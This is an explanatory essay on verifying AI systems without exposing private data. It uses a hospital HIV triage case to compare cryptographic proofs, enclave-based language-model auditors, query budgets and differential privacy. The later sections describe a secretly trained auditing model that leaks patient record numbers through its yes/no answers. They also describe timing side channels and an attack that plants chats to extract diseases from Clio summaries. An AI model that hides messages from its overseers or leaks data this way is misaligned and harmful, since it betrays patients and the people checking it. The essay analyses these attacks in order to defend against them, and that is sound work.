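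ZkAudit's method could in principle show whether a company trained a large language model on forbidden material, but it would require far too much computation at that scale. Liang and colleagues suggest scoring how well the finished model predicts a suspect text, because unusually good predictions may mean that the model memorised it. But the model might also predict a text well because the text is formulaic or because other documents quote it, so even a proof that the score is correct would be only circumstantial evidence that the company trained the model on that text.

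The hospital's proving time depends on its triage system. If the system resembles AudiFair's 100 small trees and proving time grows in proportion to the number of records, proving two scores for each of the 200,000 patients would take about 28 minutes. If it is a language model that takes 388 seconds to prove per run, the same job would take almost five years on one machine. The hospital could instead prove the results for 600 randomly chosen patients in about five and a half days. If HIV status affected none of those results, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that it affected fewer than 1,000 of the 200,000 patients, but could not conclude that it affected none.

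*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". Newer estimates for 13 billion parameters suggest that this is changing, but 131 seconds per run is still slow if a hospital has to prove every decision.

The remaining engineering work is to fit proofs into the way companies already build and operate models. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose a framework for this, ZKMLOps, which separates the logic of an audit from the underlying proof system, so a company can switch to a faster system without rebuilding the audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, when the parties want to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can recheck. The regulator's one-off question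 about the hospital is an audit of this kind. The paper favors proving only a sample when there is a heavy stream of decisions, and using enclaves when the parties are willing to trust hardware.

### When two parties hold different halves of the data

So far the hospital has held all the relevant data. Suppose instead that an outside company runs the triage system and keeps a list of patients who, according to a later review, the system ranked too low. The hospital knows who has HIV but is not allowed to tell the company. Comparing the system's error rates for patients with and without HIV requires combining the two organizations' lists.

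General multi-party computation could audit private data without exposing it, but the parties would have to send each other a lot of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer neural network this way, with protection against cheating, might require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google, needs much less communication because it only matches two lists and adds up numbers. xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, used it to build a demonstration of model auditing, described in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing*.

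In this small invented example, the company holds the middle column of the table, the hospital holds the right-hand column, and nobody sees the whole table.

| Patient | Company's log: ranked too low? | Hospital's file: HIV status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Positive |
| B | No | Positive |
| C | Yes | Positive |
| D | No | Positive |
| E | No | Negative |
| F | Yes | Negative |
| G | No | Negative |
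| H | No | Negative |

The two sides run the protocol once for each group. For the HIV-positive patients, it goes as follows:

1. The hospital scrambles the patients' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the company in random order. The company scrambles them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back.
2. The company scrambles the identifiers in its own log and sends them to the hospital. It attaches an encrypted 1 to each patient whom the system ranked too low and an encrypted 0 to each of the others.
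3. The hospital scrambles the company's identifiers a second time. Any patient on both lists now has the same doubly scrambled identifier, so the hospital can count the matches without knowing who they are.
4. The hospital adds up the encrypted numbers attached to the matches and sends the total to the company, which decrypts it.

Step 3 works because the two keys give the same result in either order. If an identifier is 5 and the keys are 3 and 2, then (5³)² and (5²)³ are both 15,625. Real systems do the same with enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes the scrambling impractical to reverse. Step 4 relies on homomorphic encryption. Google's explainer *Private Join and Compute* describes this as allowing "combining encrypted values without decrypting them first".

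The output is 4 matches, 2 of them errors, for the HIV-positive group, and 4 matches, 1 of them an error, for the other group. The regulator learns that the error rates are 50 and 25 per cent. With eight patients the difference could easily be due to chance, but the same procedure works for thousands.

In *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection*, Lazovich (2024) applied the protocol to a public dataset on race and ethnicity, so the Census Bureau's test put no secret data at risk. Lazovich's slides show that the demonstration gave each demographic group its own server. In a related experiment with a toy employment model, Walton lists exact calculation as the protocol's advantage over differential privacy. But an exact error rate for a group with only one patient would expose that patient, just as a table cell with one person in it can.

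### Receipts for past decisions

Private Join and Compute can't detect whether the company changed a log before the audit. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system designed to catch such changes. Arc is meant to let people question a model's decision long after it was made, without keeping a multi-party computation running in the meantime.

When training ends, Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to its training data. When the model later makes a decision about someone, Arc adds that person's input and result to the receipt. If the person later asks for an audit, the parties compute the agreed audit function together, and the protocol checks that their inputs match the receipt. A patient who waited six hours could keep her receipt and ask months later whether the result would have been different without her HIV status.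 If the company had replaced the model since then, the check would fail.

A company can also avoid an awkward answer by refusing to finish the computation. Arc therefore requires the audit to identify any party that makes it fail, so that a company cannot sabotage it and blame a technical fault. Arc also accepts only requests about real decisions, because someone who could invent inputs might use audits to extract private data. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a cheating party may break any rule, but that each computation includes at least one honest party.

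Lycklama and colleagues report that their method of checking inputs is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches and needs up to a million times less data. These best-case figures cover only the consistency check. The audit function still has to run as a multi-party computation. They also warn that the function's output can leak information, so someone must choose the permitted functions carefully.

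### Where the hospital's question stops being arithmetic

All these methods can prove that a computation fixed in advance gave a particular output on committed data, but not that the computation measures what the questioner had in mind.

Within this limit, a proof can show whether the coded HIV field affected a priority, because the circuit can flip the field and compare the scores. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, extends earlier fairness proofs to such counterfactual tests. If the hospital committed to its real system and records, a valid proof would settle whether the field made a difference.

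A hospital cannot currently prove that no hint of HIV in its free-text notes influenced its triage system. The proof would require a rule that decides, for every sentence a nurse might write, whether it hints at HIV, and nobody has such a rule. For example, the rule would have to catch "takes Biktarvy, partner knows", which doesn't mention HIV but names a drug that treats it.

Defenders of the cryptographic approach can reply that the regulator should replace the vague question with a precise proxy. The copyright audit in ZkAudit already replaces "did the company use my photograph?" with a numerical test of whether any training image resembles the photograph. The hospital's circuit could search every note for a fixed list of drug names, blank them out, run the triage system again and compare the priorities.

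This proxy would catch the nurse's note, but it would miss a misspelt drug name or a phrase like "goes to the Thursday clinic", if staff know that means the HIV clinic. It would also flag some people who don't have HIV, since doctors also prescribe tenofovir to treat hepatitis B and to prevent HIV infection. Once the hospital knew the list, it could tell staff to use other words.

Comparing error rates, as in the table of eight patients, is a better proxy in one respect. It measures what happened to patients with HIV, so it can detect discrimination whether the system used the coded field, a drug name or the Thursday clinic. However, it cannot separate discrimination from other explanations. For example, the system might rank patients with HIV too low because their symptoms are harder to assess. The comparison could also miss a few demotions in a large group, although the regulator wanted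 to know about even one.

So before it sees any records, the regulator has to decide which error it can tolerate. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that an audit by definition needs a predefined baseline. But someone who has read the notes and knows how the nurses write is best placed to choose a good proxy.

A language model could check the notes without a list of words, and the hospital could in principle prove the model's output, since running a model is also a computation. At zkLLM's speed, proving one run for each of 200,000 patients would take about two and a half years on one machine. The proof would show only that a particular model had produced the answer "no" from a particular note. If the model failed to recognize Biktarvy, the proof would still be valid even though the answer was wrong.

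## How does a language model act as the auditor?

A language model can do the human inspector's job. It reads the hospital's notes, makes the judgement that couldn't be written as a calculation, and answers with one word from a list both sides agreed on beforehand. Ordinary software blocks anything else it writes.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable enough model can serve as a trusted third party for tasks too complex or too loosely defined for cryptography. They call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

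### What the two sides agree on

The simplest example in the paper is Yao's two millionaires. Instead of running Yao's protocol, the two agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- a rule for inputs, which must be 32-bit whole numbers
- a rule for outputs, which must be either "first" or "second"

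Each millionaire sends in a number, and one word comes out.

In an example closer to the hospital's case, a regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data as it promises, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system. The model can read the company's code and database but can't change them, and it can output only "yes" or "no". They prompt the model to check whether the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. This prompt covers a decryption key left in a text file next to the encrypted passwords, even though it doesn't mention one. A programmer could easily write a search for unencrypted passwords, but writing one that also detects such a key would be much harder.

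Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model with this job.

- Statelessness. The model keeps nothing from the data it reads. Otherwise, it might reveal one hospital's patients while auditing another hospital.
- Controlled information flow. The two sides fix what may enter and leave, and both can verify that the system is using the agreed model, prompt and rules.
- A trustworthy and capable model. The model does the task well enough for both sides and behaves as both expect.

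Shumailov and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a thought experiment in which an open model is built into a chip. Inspectors could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They could then put it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each question to wipe its memory. The chip would be able to output only a number from 1 to 10. Shumailov and colleagues say that existing technology only partly meets the three conditions. For now, they would run the model in an enclave.

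### Where a model beats cryptography

A Trusted Capable Model Environment has the same aim as multi-party computation, which is to compute

*y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

from the parties' private inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The cost of multi-party computation depends on the size of the circuit. With a model, each party sends its input once, and the cost is that of running the model.

Cryptography usually takes less computation than a language model for small, precise tasks. Suppose two companies want to know how many customer age groups they have in common. Each writes its list as ones and zeros, so [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] means that a company targets the youngest two of five groups. A circuit compares the lists position by position and counts the places where both have a 1. Adding finer age groups or other attributes makes the circuit bigger, but Shumailov and colleagues expect the model to need roughly the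 same amount of computation. Nobody knows how to write such a circuit for a nurse's free-text notes.

A model can also be worse than a few lines of code at a precise task. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, coloured graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked whether connected points always had different colours. It answered correctly only 35 per cent of the time, though it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. An audit should therefore probably use the model to interpret language, and use ordinary code to count and compare.

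Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. Proving that the model computes *F* correctly requires an exact definition of *F*, and a question in ordinary language may not have one.

They also answer the objection that this only replaces one trusted third party with another. Trusting a human auditor, they say, means relying on that person's honesty, while trusting a model means relying on limits to what it can store and reveal. This is a good answer on privacy, because a model that has no memory and can output only one word can reveal little about patients. It doesn't help much with accuracy, because the one word can still be wrong.

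In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier gives two examples of questions that cryptography can't answer: which of two novel manuscripts has more sex scenes, and which of two business plans is riskier. He thinks people could reasonably trust a model with such questions because they can test it in their own laboratory as often as they like, and delete it once it has answered. The hospital and the regulator could test the model far more thoroughly than a human auditor by writing a thousand fictional patient files, agreeing on the right answers, and checking the model's answers against them before showing it a real file.

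A reader replied to Schneier that two people comparing incomes could agree to use a trivial program instead of a model. This is true for incomes, but there is no trivial program for judging business plans.

Schneier called the idea "still mostly science fiction today". Since then, at least two researchers have built prototypes, which differ mainly in how much the two sides must agree on before the audit begins.

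### Following one question through Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron, who works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in London, calls his design Agentic Witnessing. It uses three programs. The data holder runs one, the questioner runs another, and the third, which contains the auditing model, runs in an enclave.

Suppose the hospital's files include the source code of its triage system, the system's settings, the guidelines for staff and the patient records. The regulator wants to know whether the system takes HIV status into account. The audit would go as follows:

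1. The hospital's program signs a ticket. The ticket contains the time, a random number that it will use only once, the hospital's public key and two limits. In Rowstron's example, the questioner may ask 40 questions in a session, and the model may make 50 requests for data per question.
2. The hospital starts the auditing program in an enclave. The program generates a new pair of keys. After checking the attestation, the hospital opens a private connection and hands over the ticket. The hardware then signs a second attestation that also covers the ticket, so the regulator will be able to see which limits apply.
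3. The hospital sends the auditor a signed list with a hash of every file, which stops it from changing a file halfway through.
4. The regulator's program contacts the hospital. If the hospital accepts the audit, it signs a token that names the regulator's public key and this particular auditor. The regulator connects directly to the auditor, exchanges the token for the hardware's statement, and checks that the enclave is running the published code.
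5. The regulator's program sends a signed and numbered question, such as "Does the triage code read any field that could reveal HIV status?"
6. The model looks for the answer. It can list files, read a file or search all of them, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. It might search for "HIV" and find nothing, then open the table of risk weights and notice a weight for antiretroviral drugs.
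7. The model reaches a verdict, and a simple filter checks it. The filter passes only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It accepts these only in lower case, so the model can't hide a message in its choice of capitals.
8. The auditor sends the verdict to the hospital, which signs it to acknowledge the verdict and the evidence it supplied. The auditor adds the question, signs the result with the key from step 2 and sends it to the regulator. The regulator gets a signed "true" with no explanation.

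During the audit, the hospital sees which files the model requests. Afterwards, it receives a log of the questions and the model's reasoning, which only the hospital can decrypt.

The regulator's program also contains a language model, which breaks a broad question into small ones and uses each answer to choose the next. After the "true" in step 8, the next question might be whether a record of antiretroviral drugs ever lowers a patient's priority. Rowstron tried this on the source code of his own system, asking whether the code implemented the design in his paper. The questioner's model split this into eight smaller questions. The auditing model made 86 requests for data to answer them, and the whole process took about eight minutes.

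In step 8, the hospital learns the verdict before the regulator receives the certificate. It can't change the verdict, but it could obstruct the audit by refusing to sign. The regulator should probably count a refusal as a failed audit, since a hospital with a good verdict has little reason to refuse.

The limits of 40 questions and 50 requests per question allow the model 2,000 requests in a session. If each request fetches one patient's record, the model can read at most 1 per cent of the hospital's 200,000 records. For the rest, it depends on searches that the hospital's own software carries out. The hospital could raise the limits, but the design seems better suited to source code, where a few files may be enough to answer a question. Rowstron believes that the design would work for any kind of data, but his experiments cover only code. In those experiments, the auditor sent what it read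 to an outside company's model, so the files did not stay inside an enclave.

### Agreeing on everything first

In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, Rinberg (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on the whole computation before either sends any private data. They write it as a plan, a graph of inputs, steps and outputs. Each step is either Python code or a prompt for a named open model, and the links show which results feed into which steps. Both sides sign the graph and every item in it. They then encrypt their data with the enclave's public key and send it in. The enclave runs the plan and releases only the outputs the plan lists.

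*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) applies the same kind of plan to AI companies that monitor their customers' chats for dangerous uses. A customer can't normally tell whether the company is looking for bioweapons or for political opinions, since the same software can do either. Under a signed plan, the enclave never runs a query outside the agreed scope, and changing the scope requires new signatures from both sides.

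Rinberg's prototype includes an example of this. A user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and a fictional AI company called OpenBrain may ask only what share of the conversations are about work. The plan has four steps:

1. A model compares OpenBrain's prompt with the published monitoring policy and marks it valid or invalid. If the prompt is invalid, the process stops.
2. A model uses the prompt to classify the conversations.
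3. A piece of code scans the result for personal information and enforces a minimum group size of three.
4. A model checks the result against the policy again. OpenBrain sees the totals only if they pass.

The prototype runs on real enclave hardware, unlike Rowstron's, and anyone can check that the code in the enclave matches the published version. But it doesn't yet keep data private, because a visitor can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted. A restart may also erase the plans, and no determined opponent has tried to break the system. Rinberg discloses all these gaps. So far, the prototype shows that a signed plan can run from start to finish in an enclave.

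### A plan for the hospital

A plan could answer the regulator's original question, whether the triage system has ever lowered a patient's priority because of HIV status. The hospital would supply its patient files, its triage log and a copy of the triage system. The plan might contain these steps:

1. Code checks that there is a file for every patient in the log.
2. A model reads each patient's notes and marks every phrase that suggests HIV. It should mark "takes Biktarvy" and, if the prompt explains local habits, "goes to the Thursday clinic".
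3. Code makes a second copy of each file, deletes the marked phrases and sets the HIV field to negative.
4. Code runs the triage system on both copies and compares the priorities.
5. Code outputs "yes" if any patient ranked lower with the original file than with the edited one, "no" if none did, and "unsure" if any step failed.

This plan uses the model only to recognise hints in ordinary language, which the circuit couldn't do. Code does the rest, and both sides can read it before they sign. The model also works through every file, so the hospital doesn't have to run searches for it. However, one bad edit could produce a false "yes" for the whole hospital, because the regulator asked whether this had *ever* happened.

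The hospital and the regulator would probably argue most about the prompt in step 2. For example, the hospital might say that "repeated chest infections" is a symptom and that deleting it would change how urgently the patient needs care. The regulator might answer that the triage system could have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of HIV. A prompt to keep symptoms could make the audit miss discrimination that works through them, but a prompt to delete them could make it count a sound medical judgement as discrimination.

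Rinberg compares this negotiation to drafting a contract, where one side writes a draft and the other edits it until both are satisfied. Prompts add a difficulty, because two versions that look equivalent to a lawyer may produce different answers from a model. He wants tools that let both sides see what answers a prompt produces on various examples before they sign, and he has built a simple plan editor as a start. In the hospital's case, the examples would have to be invented patients, since the regulator may not see real ones. Invented examples could mislead, as the mock data did in the LinkedIn pilot. A prompt that works on tidy invented notes may do badly on real notes that contain nurses' abbreviations.

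### Who writes the questions, and when

In Agentic Witnessing, the regulator alone writes the questions and can wait for each answer before writing the next. The hospital limits the number of questions but not their content, so once it has accepted the audit, it has no veto like Dailymotion's. The basic protocol therefore lets the regulator ask whether the mayor is HIV-positive, and an answer of "true" would reveal the diagnosis. Rowstron suggests an optional extension in which the data holder approves each question before the model answers it. This would protect the mayor but also let the hospital reject a question about discrimination.

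With a signed plan, both sides write the questions before any data goes in. The hospital can refuse to sign, but the regulator will then know which question the hospital refused to answer. A regulator with legal powers could also require every hospital to sign a standard plan. The disadvantage is that the regulator can't ask follow-up questions unless both sides sign a new plan. If the verdict is "yes", the regulator may want to ask whether the cause was the HIV field or the drug names, but by then the hospital knows that the answer may hurt it.

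The two sides can also sign a policy instead of an exact question, as in the OpenBrain example. The policy might allow any question about triage decisions that concerns at least 100 patients and names none of them. The regulator could then submit new questions during the audit, and a model would check each one against the policy. This gives the regulator much of the freedom of Agentic Witnessing, but the protection against prying depends on how well the model interprets the policy. For example, a regulator might try to get around the policy by asking about "patients who held public office in this town", and the model might approve the question even though it concerns fewer than 100 patients.

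This only helps if someone thinks of the right question, and human inspectors are still better at that. Rinberg proposes combining inspectors with plans. An independent evaluator works inside an organisation, finds out which questions are worth asking and turns them into plans, which could then run regularly and release, say, one bit a week. The evaluator returns periodically to look for new questions and to confirm that the old plans are still connected to the real systems. This would expose far less than a permanent inspector does, although the evaluator would still see private records on each visit and remember them.

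### Tying a verdict to a program

Sometimes the program itself is secret. Suppose an outside company supplies the triage system and refuses to show its source code to the hospital or the regulator. Remote attestation would then give the regulator only the program's hash, which doesn't show what the program does.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read the private code during attestation and check it for whatever worries the user. They call the result a "soft guarantee". In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) works out how to attach such a verdict to the program that is actually running. In the hospital's case, it would work like this:

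1. The regulator chooses the audit settings, including the prompts if the auditor is a language model. These settings are public.
2. The company feeds its source code into an auditing program in an enclave. The program computes the code's hash and carries out the audit, and the hardware signs a statement containing the hash, the settings and the verdict.
3. Another enclave turns the same source code into a working program. The hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the hash of the finished program.
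4. The hospital installs the program, and its server reports the hash of what it is running.
5. The regulator checks that the hashes match.

Suppose the audit statement is that source code 7c1 does not use HIV status, the build statement is that source code 7c1 produced program e52, and the server reports that it is running e52. The regulator can then conclude, without seeing the source code or the program, that the audit covered the program in use. If the company changes a line of code and installs the new version, the server will report a different hash, which won't match the build statement. The auditing and building programs must be open to inspection, or the regulator would have to trust whoever wrote them.

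An auditor learns little from reading the source code of a triage system that is itself a language model, because the system's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. With Imamura's method, the auditing program can instead take the file of weights, run a test on the model and attach the score to the file's hash. The test could use pairs of invented patients who differ only in HIV status.

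Imamura's prototype checks code with a syntax check and Bandit, a scanner for security flaws in Python, instead of a language model. It therefore demonstrates the signed link between code and verdict, but provides no evidence about how well a model would judge the code.

The company could also run many audits and show the regulator only the favourable results. Imamura recommends that the party relying on the verdict prescribe the settings, so that the company can't choose a lenient test. Prescribed settings may not be enough when the auditor is a language model, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it wrongly passes a discriminatory program one time in 20. If its errors are independent, a company that runs the audit 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. The regulator would have to start the audit itself or know how many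 times the company had run it.

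## How much can a yes-or-no answer reveal?

An auditing model that can output only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" can't reveal a patient's file in a single answer, but a questioner can still extract a secret piece by piece. Rowstron gives the example of someone who asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. The obvious defence is to limit the number of questions, which works well for large files but badly for short facts.

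### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the questioner asks *K* questions, each with *A* permitted answers. One question has *A* possible outcomes, two have *A* × *A*, and *K* questions have *A*^*K*. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so the answers together reveal at most

log₂(*A*^*K*) = *K* × log₂(*A*) bits.

Rowstron allows four possible answers to each question, so each answer reveals at most 2 bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, or about ten characters of plain text. Most of the codebases in his experiments were around 20 megabytes, or 160 million bits, so nobody could reconstruct one from a single session.

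The same count limits how much the answers can help someone guess a secret. Let *p* be the questioner's best chance of guessing it before the audit. Each full list of answers leads her to one final guess, so she has at most *A*^*K* possible final guesses. Each has at most a chance *p* of being right, so her overall chance is at most *A*^*K* × *p*. This holds even if she chooses each question based on earlier answers. For a random 256-bit key, 80 bits of answers raise her chance from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶, which is still negligible.

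A patient's identity is much easier to find. Suppose someone at the regulator wants to know which of the hospital's 200,000 patients most recently tested positive for HIV. She asks whether that patient's record number is above 100,000, then keeps halving the range. She needs eighteen questions, because seventeen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 131,072 patients and eighteen can distinguish 262,144. With 40 questions, she could identify two patients. She would need only ten if she already knew that the patient was one of 1,000 people from a particular village, and only one to find out whether the mayor has HIV.

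### Keeping the budget

A query budget must also apply across sessions. Four sessions of 80 bits each could reveal up to 320 bits, more than enough for the entire 256-bit key. In practice the questioner would probably need seven sessions, because an ordinary true-or-false answer carries only one bit. To get two bits per answer, she would have to make the model use "unsure" and "error" as a code.

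Rowstron's auditing program keeps nothing after a session, so it can't count questions across sessions. The hospital can keep the count because it signs a ticket for each one. It should count all questioners together, since an insurer and a newspaper with 40 questions each could pool their answers. But under a shared limit, one questioner could use up another's questions, and the hospital would have a plausible excuse to refuse follow-up questions it finds awkward. The regulator should therefore set the limit, and its own share of it, before the first session.

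A tight limit on questions can also cut an honest audit short. Rowstron's 21 audits of research code used between 23 and 54 questions each, and seven of them used more than 40. Each audit covered five broad questions, so a regulator with a single concern might need to ask fewer.

There is no purely technical way to choose the number. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

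### Timing and hidden messages

The count of 80 bits covers only the words of the answers, but the questioner can also measure how long each answer takes. When Rowstron audited his own code, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds, and those that needed more requests for data generally took longer. Suppose the regulator asks whether Jane Smith's file mentions HIV. A quick "false" may mean that the hospital has no such file, while a slow one may mean that the model read a long file and found nothing. The regulator could probably tell from the delay whether she is a patient.

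If the questioner can distinguish 16 response times, each reply has 4 × 16 = 64 possible forms and carries up to 6 bits instead of 2. Forty replies could then carry 240 bits, nearly the whole key in one session.

The remedy is to release every answer after the same delay. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes, so 40 questions would take over 13 hours. If the model hasn't finished in time, the program can return "error", which the count already includes. Rowstron did not implement the delay. He expects irregular network delays to hide some of the timing when the model runs on an outside company's servers, but those delays would disappear if the model ran inside the enclave. A fixed delay also doesn't prevent leaks from the hardware itself, such as through its power use.

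The model's verdicts might also contain hidden information. Suppose someone has secretly trained the model to leak patients' record numbers. The regulator asks eighteen harmless questions about staff training, and an accomplice at the regulator reads the sequence of "true" and "false" answers as a patient's record number in binary. Anyone who checked the questions beforehand would find nothing wrong with them.

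The 80-bit limit still holds in this case because, unlike an instruction to be discreet, it depends only on what can leave the enclave and not on the model's honesty. But 80 bits is enough to encode four patients' record numbers. The hospital can look for this cheating in its private log, since a model that answers in code will often give wrong answers to plain questions. Cheating is harder to detect on borderline questions, where either verdict is defensible, but comparing the verdicts of several different models would help.

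### Adding noise to protect one patient

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about each patient, which a query budget does not. The simplest way to apply it to a yes-or-no question is randomised response. The program works out the true answer, then gives it with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and gives the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it tells the truth 73 per cent of the time. A "true" is then 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the mayor has HIV as if he doesn't, and 2.7 is e¹, exactly the ratio that the definition allows. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 500 chance, a "true" would raise it to only about 1 in 185.

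No other procedure can be more accurate at the same ε when the answer depends on one person's record. *PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) shows that the rates of wrong yeses and wrong noes must add up to at least 2 / (e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 that minimum is 54 per cent, or 27 per cent each if the two rates are equal.

The protection weakens with each answer. Under the basic rule for combining answers, 40 answers at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 40. One patient's record could then make a particular sequence of answers e⁴⁰ times as likely, or more than 200 million billion times, which is almost no guarantee. The regulator could ask about the mayor 40 times and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. To keep the total at ε = 1, the hospital would have to give each answer an ε of 0.025. It would then tell the truth only 50.6 per cent of the time, so each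 answer would be little better than a coin toss.

The hospital can do better when the question concerns a number of patients, because its chance of answering "yes" can rise with each one. Takahashi and Hiraoka derive the fastest rise that differential privacy permits. If π is the chance of "yes" at one count, the chance at the next count can be no higher than the smaller of

e^ε × π and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − π).

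Suppose the hospital tests each patient separately for demotion because of HIV and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false "yes" when there are no cases. At ε = 1, the formula gives these limits for a single question:

| Patients demoted because of HIV | Highest possible chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 6 | 99% |

So a differentially private audit would usually miss a single case but could reliably detect six. If a total ε of 1 were split equally among 40 such questions, the hospital would need at least 93 cases before "yes" became as likely as "no". That is still a small fraction of 200,000 patients, and a regulator looking for systematic discrimination might accept that threshold.

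### Reconstructing records from counts

Questioners often want counts as well as yes-or-no answers, and a count reveals more. A count between 0 and 200,000 can carry 17.6 bits of information, so 40 exact counts can carry about 700 bits.

A minimum group size, such as the 100 patients that the sample policy for signed plans requires, doesn't solve the problem. The regulator could ask how many patients in a group of 100 have HIV, then ask again with the mayor added to the group. If the number goes up by one, the mayor has HIV.

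Adding small errors to the counts doesn't protect the records either. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who gets enough counts, for enough different groups, can reconstruct almost every person's record unless the errors are at least on the order of the square root of the number of people. For 200,000 patients that is about 450, so rounding each count to the nearest ten would give little protection. The attack treats the counts as simultaneous equations, in which the errors largely cancel out.

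Reconstructing all 200,000 records this way would take at least hundreds of thousands of counts. A budget of 40 prevents this, but it would be possible on a public website that let anyone request unlimited counts.

### Reports drawn from private conversations

AI companies already publish findings from conversations that outsiders can't read. Anthropic introduced a tool for this called Clio in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

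1. A small language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those graded 1 or 2.

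A free-text description can reveal far more than a one-word verdict, and none of these steps mathematically limits how much. *Clio* (2024) acknowledged that personal details might survive several stages if the safeguards failed together. It also warned that a description could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio against an attacker who plants conversations in the data. They added invented medical chats to 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from Clio's published descriptions. With Qwen models running the system, the attacker confidently named a disease for 65 per cent of patients and was right for 98 per cent of those. With Anthropic's Claude models, the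 attacker did so for only 17 per cent of patients but was always right.

The privacy grader did not help. In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms and extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and the grader flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top mark, and its output cited the absence of names or addresses. The minimum cluster size didn't help much either, because the attacker's own conversations counted towards it.

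The attack became much harder as the data grew. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it succeeded for 2 per cent of patients. Even if a company would count that as a small rate, it is serious for the patients affected.

Anthropic has since opened the tool to outsiders in a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for about 250,000 conversations and saw only the categories and percentages. Anthropic reviewed the questions beforehand, and its staff checked every cluster before release. Mistakes were hard to catch because a badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to check.

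A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because it announces the sampling period only after a study. Planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review.

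Annamalai and colleagues answer that a participating researcher, or an acquaintance of one, would know the study's design in advance. The Imperial team worked from finished clusters and couldn't have planted anything, so its failure is not evidence against this attack. Anthropic is probably right that the attack would be difficult on the live system. But its argument is about the difficulty of getting conversations into the sample, and the system still relies on a model to leave a disease out of the description.

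The appendix also describes a leak by subtraction. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the report lists 70 per cent as low frustration and 29 per cent as medium, the remaining conversation must be high frustration, even if the tool suppressed that category. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or group.

### Successors with a mathematical guarantee

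Urania, a 2025 system from Liu and colleagues, does the same job with differential privacy. It adds randomness when it forms the clusters, chooses keywords to describe them, and counts them. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on it too. At ε = 25, only 15 to 51 per cent of the attacker's confident claims were right, depending on the model, compared with 58 to 100 per cent at ε = 50. Both values of ε are far too large to guarantee much privacy, so the result at ε = 25 suggests that noise can hinder this particular attack even when the formal guarantee is weak. Urania also protects single conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses an illness in thirty chats gets less protection.

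Google researchers combined differential privacy with sealed hardware enclaves in *Toward Provably Private Analytics and Insights into GenAI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). A language model in an enclave turns each user's text into structured answers, and the system releases only differentially private totals. Outsiders can verify that the data goes through only these steps. An error by the model can distort the totals, but it can't put one user's words into a published summary.

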